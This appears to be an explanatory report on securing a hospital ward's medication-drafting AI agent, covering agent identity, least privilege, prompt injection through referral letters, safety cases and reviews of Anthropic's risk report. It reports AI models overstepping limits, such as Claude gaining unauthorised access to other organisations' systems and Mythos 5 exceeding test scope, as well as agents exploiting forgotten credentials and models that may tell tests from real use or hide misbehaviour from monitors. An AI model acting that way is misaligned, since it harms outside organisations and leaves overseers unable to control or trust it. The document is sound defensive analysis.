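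The request should carry the agent program's own identity. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six national agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommend that developers give each agent its own cryptographic keys or certificates. If the agent program used the nurse's password instead, the order system couldn't tell them apart, and the agent program could approve its own drafts. According to NIST's *Back to the Future*, an article on agent identity, people commonly share their credentials with agents, which makes it hard to hold anyone accountable.

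The agencies also want agents to prove that they are running unmodified code. On the ward, this proof would cover the agent program but not the model, which the provider can update without changing the program's certificate. The hospital could add the model's version to the agent's identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) leaves open which details such an identity must include.

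The nurse also delegates some authority. Let N be the set of actions the nurse may take, P the set the hospital ever permits the agent program to take, and T the set this task requires. The agent program should be able to take only the actions in

N ∩ P ∩ T.

The nurse may approve drafts but the agent program may not, so the permissions for this task exclude approval. The agent program may submit drafts for any patient on the ward, but the task concerns only one, so the permissions exclude the others. They let the agent program read this patient's record and letters and submit this patient's drafts. The login system writes these permissions into a signed pass, called an access token (unrelated to a language model's tokens), which the agent program attaches to each request. NIST recommends tying the pass to a secret key, so that a thief who copies only the pass can't use it.

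Delegation becomes harder to control when one agent asks another for help. In Clinton's example from Anthropic, an agent that couldn't change code got one that could to make a repair, so it effectively had the permissions of both, A₁ ∪ A₂. NIST describes the Transaction Tokens specification, which is meant to pass the original permissions along a chain of agents and narrow them as they are delegated. Limiting the second agent to permissions that both agents had, A₁ ∩ A₂, would stop the first from gaining permissions by asking, but it would also have prevented the useful repair at Anthropic.

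The policy engine can base its decision on the request, the organisation's information about the requester and their device, the requirements for the resource, and reports of current threats. Rose and colleagues add that it can check for unusual patterns in the requester's recent requests. These checks leave important gaps for the apixaban draft.

| What the decision point can know | What it can't know |
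|---|---|
| The request comes from the approved agent program | Which text led the model to write it |
| The nurse is on duty and asked for drafts for this patient | Whether the nurse would want this dose |
| The task includes submitting drafts | Whether 10 milligrams is right for the patient |
| The number and timing of the requests are normal | Whether an intruder caused a normal-looking request |

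The permission should end once the task is complete. The policy administrator can close a connection when the work is done, when time runs out or when there is a security alert. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn against checking permissions only when an agent starts. In one of their scenarios, a customer support agent keeps using stored permissions after an attacker has compromised its scheduling component. The attacker uses those permissions to reach account functions that should have required a new check.

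On the ward, the pass could expire after ten minutes, or earlier if the assistant finishes. The draft stays on the nurse's screen after the pass expires, until someone approves or rejects it.

### When each task needs its own policy

The pass is only as narrow as T, the set of actions the task requires, and someone has to work out which actions belong in T. This is the difficulty in applying least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access it needs. A conventional phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and a reviewer can compare the list with the code.

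Christodorescu and colleagues explain why this doesn't work for a general-purpose agent. Suppose a user tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 on a software development site, saying that the work is done. The agent needs permission only to open that issue and write in its comment box. Nobody could have written this policy before the user gave the instruction, so software has to derive an exact policy from an ordinary sentence, which may leave out a lot.

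Suppose the user then asks for a summary of the same issue. The agent no longer needs to write comments, so its permissions should change. It could start again with an empty prompt, which is secure but discards what it has found out. If it keeps the prompt, the new policy must be derived while the prompt may contain an attacker's text. Christodorescu and colleagues propose policy languages precise enough for software to work out how each new policy changes the agent's overall privileges, but present this as a research problem.

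The ward assistant is an easier case because it does similar work for each patient, so the hospital can write most of the policy in advance. But if a letter mentions kidney disease, the assistant needs a recent blood test. If the model can grant itself access to test results, the author of a letter can also grant it access through the letter's text. If a nurse has to approve each request, the nurse may soon stop reading them. NIST compares this to an attack in which someone floods a person's phone with login requests until the person accepts one. For blood tests, the hospital would do better to allow access to the current patient's results from the start, since reading them adds little risk. Allowing every kind of access that some patient might require from the start would be harder to justify.

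The Frontier Model Forum also regards granting permissions only when a task needs them, and revoking them immediately afterwards, as an open problem. It points out that temporary permissions make agents less convenient for recurring work, such as updating a calendar daily from new emails.

### What the 2026 guidance asks for

Booth and colleagues published their concept paper at NIST in February 2026 to invite comments on a possible project. They ask how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions, and how an agent can prove its authority to act for someone else. The proposed project would apply existing identity standards to agents inside organisations and track where prompts and data come from. It would not initially cover outside agents from untrusted sources.

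In a later article that draws on the public comments, NIST advises against not only shared passwords but also long-lived keys, broad permissions, agents that run under a user's own account, and too much reliance on human approval. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, has a summary of the comments, and more material is to follow on a rolling basis. The page now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the concept paper used "AI". The planned practice guide had not appeared by November 2026. NIST already has a practice guide for zero trust in general, *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, which describes example systems and involved 24 collaborators.

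The six agencies go further than NIST. Their guidance, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. For these tasks, the agencies want a central decision point to check every request and agents to receive credentials for high-impact actions only when needed. People have to approve such actions in advance, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again urged organisations to follow the guidance and mentioned ways to interrupt or halt agents.

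Taken literally, this advice rules out the ward assistant, which reads patient records and drafts medication orders. If a nurse approves every draft, the risk of a wrong order is lower, but the records are just as sensitive.

The agencies recommend zero trust and the hazard analysis methods STPA and STPA-Sec. They argue that the security risks of agents often come from interactions between components, which an analysis of each component alone would miss. A hospital that followed their advice would need to draw both trust boundaries and system boundaries.

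Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) announced a framework on 27 May with three levels of protection and eight implementation phases. It calls for cryptographic identities, permissions limited to each task, and protection against attackers who plant false information in an agent's memory. According to the security vendor Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide*, the highest level is meant for regulated industries and anywhere a breach would have severe consequences, which would include a hospital. The blog post *Zero Trust, Zero Citations* dismisses the framework as advertising because it names no authors or sources. Anthropic does sell agents, but its main recommendations closely resemble those of the six agencies, which don't sell them.

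### Who is asking, and why?

An identity check establishes who is making a request but not why. The intruder's dose of 10 milligrams of apixaban reaches the dose checker in a request from the real agent program, on behalf of a real nurse, for the right patient. Rose and colleagues warned in 2020 that an attacker might trick a software agent into performing a task that the attacker has no permission to perform. Anthropic concedes that traditional access controls won't stop agents from misusing legitimate permissions.

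Strong identity can make an attack harder to notice. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that manages purchasing and has broad access to an organisation's finances. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then alters contracts and approves payments through the agent. The logs look legitimate because the agent performed every action under a trusted identity.

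Defenders of zero trust can reply that narrow permissions limit the damage. If the agent can submit drafts for all 30 patients on a ward, one malicious letter could affect all of them. If the agent has a pass for only one patient, the letter can affect only that patient, though the danger to that patient is the same. The reply also assumes that the agent can't get around its limits. NIST warns that even a tightly restricted agent may exploit a software flaw or find forgotten credentials, much as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

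A provenance record shows where information came from, which an identity check does not. If the record shows that the model has read a referral letter, the policy engine can require someone to confirm the dose, as designs with information-flow labels do. But many new patients arrive with a letter, and the record can't show whether a particular letter misled the model.

Asking the agent to explain itself doesn't solve this. Booth and colleagues ask how an agent might convey the intent of its actions, and the six agencies suggest comparing what an agent says it intends with what it does. That comparison could expose an agent that says it will summarise a file and then deletes it. But the ward's model could truthfully state that it intends to draft an order for apixaban and then do so, and the comparison would find no discrepancy.

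Another reply is to limit what an agent can do, whatever its reasons. The Frontier Model Forum describes a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can be tricked into sending secrets to an attacker, so one proposal is never to give an agent all three at once. The ward assistant reads private records and untrusted letters, but none of its tools can send a message outside the hospital, so an intruder would find it hard to steal records through it, provided the model provider keeps the prompts secret. The rule doesn't protect against the wrong apixaban dose, because that harms the patient without any data leaving the hospital.

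The hospital can limit this effect too. Ordinary code could hold any draft whose dose differs from the one in the patient record until someone confirms the dose with the patient or the clinic. This check would stop the 10 milligrams of apixaban regardless of who asked for it or why. If the letter introduced a drug that wasn't yet in the record, the code would have no dose to compare, so someone would still have to judge whether the drug and dose made sense for the patient.

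## What the placement of the model changes in a safety case

Before nurses start using the ward assistant, the hospital should be able to explain why it considers the assistant safe enough. In a safety case, engineers set out that explanation as a structured argument about one stated use. Evidence supports smaller claims, which support the top claim, the conclusion the engineers want to defend. They also write down their assumptions. A reviewer can then challenge any step without rejecting the whole argument.

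What a reviewer should challenge first depends on how the engineers have classified the language model.

### Three arguments for the ward assistant

The table sketches one argument for each way of treating the model. The evidence is invented, like the ward.

| | Trusted component | Untrusted processor of input | Actor with its own authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top claim | At most 1 draft in 100 has a drug or dose that is wrong for the patient | Whatever the model writes, no dose from a letter reaches the pharmacy until someone has confirmed it with the patient or the clinic | The model does not try to mislead staff, and if one copy did, the other safeguards would stop a dangerous order |
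| Evidence | Pharmacists checked the model's drafts for 1,000 past admissions and found 3 errors | Engineers reviewed the code around the model, then replaced the model with a program that sends hostile tool calls, and no unconfirmed dose got through | The evidence for an untrusted model, plus tests of whether the model hides conflicts between documents and how often a second copy misses the same error |
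| Weakest assumption | Future letters resemble the test letters, and nobody writes one to mislead the model | The installed system matches the one the engineers tested | The model behaves on the ward as it does in tests |

With 3 errors in 1,000 drafts, the upper bound on the error rate for similar letters is again about 0.8%, which supports the top claim for a trusted model. But a hospital that processes 200,000 drafts a year could get up to 1,600 wrong ones, so it would need further claims about the dose checker and the nurse. It would also have to repeat the test for every new version of the model, because all the evidence comes from one version.

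The evidence for the untrusted model doesn't involve the model, so it remains valid when the provider releases an update. But it depends on the engineers' diagram showing every connection in the real system. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which this kind of assumption was false. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the test to the open internet, and Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search overlooked some transcripts, including the fourth case, from January 2026. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

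If an engineer had argued that these tests were safe because the model couldn't reach the internet, the reasoning would have been valid but the premise false. The hospital can guard against such errors by testing the installed system as well as the design, for example by trying every night to reach an outside address from the agent program's server.

Evidence about a model's aims is harder to collect. Britain's AI Security Institute ran a hacking test, with internet access deliberately left on, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The ward assistant has three narrow tools and no hacking task, so the hospital can't apply this rate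 to the assistant's drafts. But the incident is a good reason to test the assistant in situations where breaking a rule would help it finish its task.

Such tests are less informative if the model can distinguish them from ordinary use. METR (2026) raised this problem in March, in its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR also noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. The hospital could reduce the problem by feeding past admissions through the software the ward uses every day, so that a test looks like ordinary work.

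### Inside the safety boundary and outside the trusted computing base

The hospital can put the model inside the safety boundary and outside the trusted computing base at the same time. The model belongs in the hazard analysis because the hospital controls how the ward uses it. But if the surrounding code keeps every unconfirmed dose out of letters, nothing the model writes can break that rule, so the model is outside the trusted computing base for that rule.

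The same model can still be a trusted component for another claim in the safety case, such as the claim that every new patient gets all the drugs they need, because the surrounding code can't check a draft that the model never writes. For that claim, the hospital needs the kind of evidence it would collect for any trusted component, at least about omissions. It could avoid needing this evidence by having a pharmacist list each patient's drugs independently, but the assistant would then save much less work.

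### What the hospital and the developer can each claim

The company that develops a general-purpose model has to answer for uses it doesn't know about. It controls the training, the tests before release and the choice of which version to sell, but not which tools a hospital connects to the model or whether the nurse has time to read the drafts. The developer and the hospital therefore each have to treat some of the other's claims as assumptions.

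| Claim | Who can support it | Can the other side assume it? |
|---|---|---|
| This version resisted injected instructions at a stated rate in a stated test | Developer | Yes, for similar attacks, prompts and tools |
| The model will not change without notice | Developer | Yes, if the contract requires it and the hospital records the version |
| The model reads this ward's letters correctly | Hospital | The developer has no need to, and can't establish it for the hospital |
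| The model can only submit drafts for one patient at a time | Hospital | Yes, for this hospital, but not for other customers |
| The model is safe | Neither | No, because the claim doesn't mention a use |

A claim taken from one safety case into another should keep its conditions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low. The rating covers catastrophic harm through eight pathways, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data or undermining decisions in a major government. Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that the report explicitly excludes honest mistakes. A misread dose is an honest mistake, so a hospital arguing that the model is safe to use on a ward can't cite the rating to support any claim about doses.

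Anthropic also has to make assumptions about its customers. It considers catastrophic harm less likely from outside use than from use within the company, but if a model does misbehave in outside use, it considers the harm only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". This caution seems right, because Anthropic can't inspect every customer's safeguards.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's assessment covered its models as of 15 July 2026, including Mythos 5 and Model 2, a somewhat more capable model that the company used only internally. Anthropic counted a model as misaligned if its processing contained something that could influence its output and that a fully informed, reasonable person would find unethical or clearly objectionable.

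Anthropic divided the main risk into three kinds of misalignment: known, unknown but present across many situations, and unknown and confined to particular situations. For each kind k, it broke the risk down into three factors:

risk(k) = P(k) × H(k) × U(k),

where P(k) is the probability that this misalignment occurs, H(k) is the expected harm if it does, and U(k) is the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Evidence about a model's aims can justify a low P, and evidence about its surroundings can justify a low U. H can be low simply because the model isn't capable enough to do much damage.

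Much of the argument depends on Anthropic's claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning they probably can't misbehave in ways that escape its oversight. Anthropic concedes, as Mowshowitz notes, that many of its other claims would fail without this one. If a model can hide what it does, a clean record no longer shows that P is low, and monitoring can't be relied on to keep U low.

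Anthropic thought its claims implied a very low risk, but rated the risk "low" because it had become less certain. METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the rating was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and on its efforts to train models to behave well.

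They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Mowshowitz also doubts the monitoring, because Anthropic discovered the accidental internet access only when events at OpenAI prompted it to search old transcripts.

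Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

The company and its reviewers agreed on the rating but not on how well the evidence supported it. This disagreement matters for a safety case because the reason for a conclusion determines when someone has to reconsider it.

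### How a conclusion expires

Some invented figures show what happens when limited capability does most of the work. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, a 1% chance that a misaligned model could carry out a catastrophic plan, and a 50% chance that safeguards would fail to stop it. The risk is

0.10 × 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.05%.

If the next model could carry out the plan half the time, the risk would be 2.5%, fifty times as high, even with the same alignment and safeguards. The real increase could be larger, because a more capable model might also be better at evading the safeguards.

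A developer therefore has to know how capable its model is, and this has become harder to measure. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June and could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities from the results. It judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but based this partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as being less confident about Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

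In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk through automating research, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR also estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. At twice the speed, a safety margin that would have lasted a year would last about six months.

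A record of safe use has a similar limitation, because a new model has no such record on the day of its release. METR agreed in March that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk, partly because the model had been in public use for several weeks without a major incident.

Engineers can write into the safety case when its evidence expires. Anthropic's (2025) pilot report on Claude Opus 4 listed the conditions under which its analysis would also cover a later model. Opus 4.1 met them, while Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. The hospital could similarly state that its evidence about the model's behaviour expires when the provider changes the version, and keep using the old version until the new one has passed the same tests.

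Its argument for an untrusted model should last longer, but it isn't permanent either. The hostile test program sends only the tool calls that its programmers thought of, so a more capable model might find a flaw in the surrounding code that they missed.

### Does any boundary fit a general-purpose model?

One could object that no fixed boundary suits a general-purpose model. The same model may draft medication orders for a hospital and write software for a bank, and its developer can't list every environment where it will run. Mowshowitz makes a related objection to Anthropic's claim that its eight pathways are sufficient. He argues that Anthropic developed its arguments with these pathways in mind, so its success in handling them is weak evidence about dangers it didn't foresee.

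The hospital can limit its safety case to one version of the model, with three tools, drafting orders for newly admitted patients on one ward, rather than defend the model in general. Engineers can draw and test the boundary of this deployment. If doctors start using the model for discharge prescriptions, the safety case no longer covers what they are doing, and the hospital has to extend the case or stop that use.

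After the attack on Hugging Face, the hospital's description of the deployment should include every system that the agent program can reach, not just the assistant's purpose.

The reply helps the developer less. Anthropic can describe its own internal use of a model in detail and write a safety case for that. It can also require customers to keep to certain uses, but it can't be sure they will. When a customer connects the model to new tools and writes no safety case, the developer has to rely mostly on claims that the model itself is unlikely to be misaligned or is not yet capable enough to do great harm.
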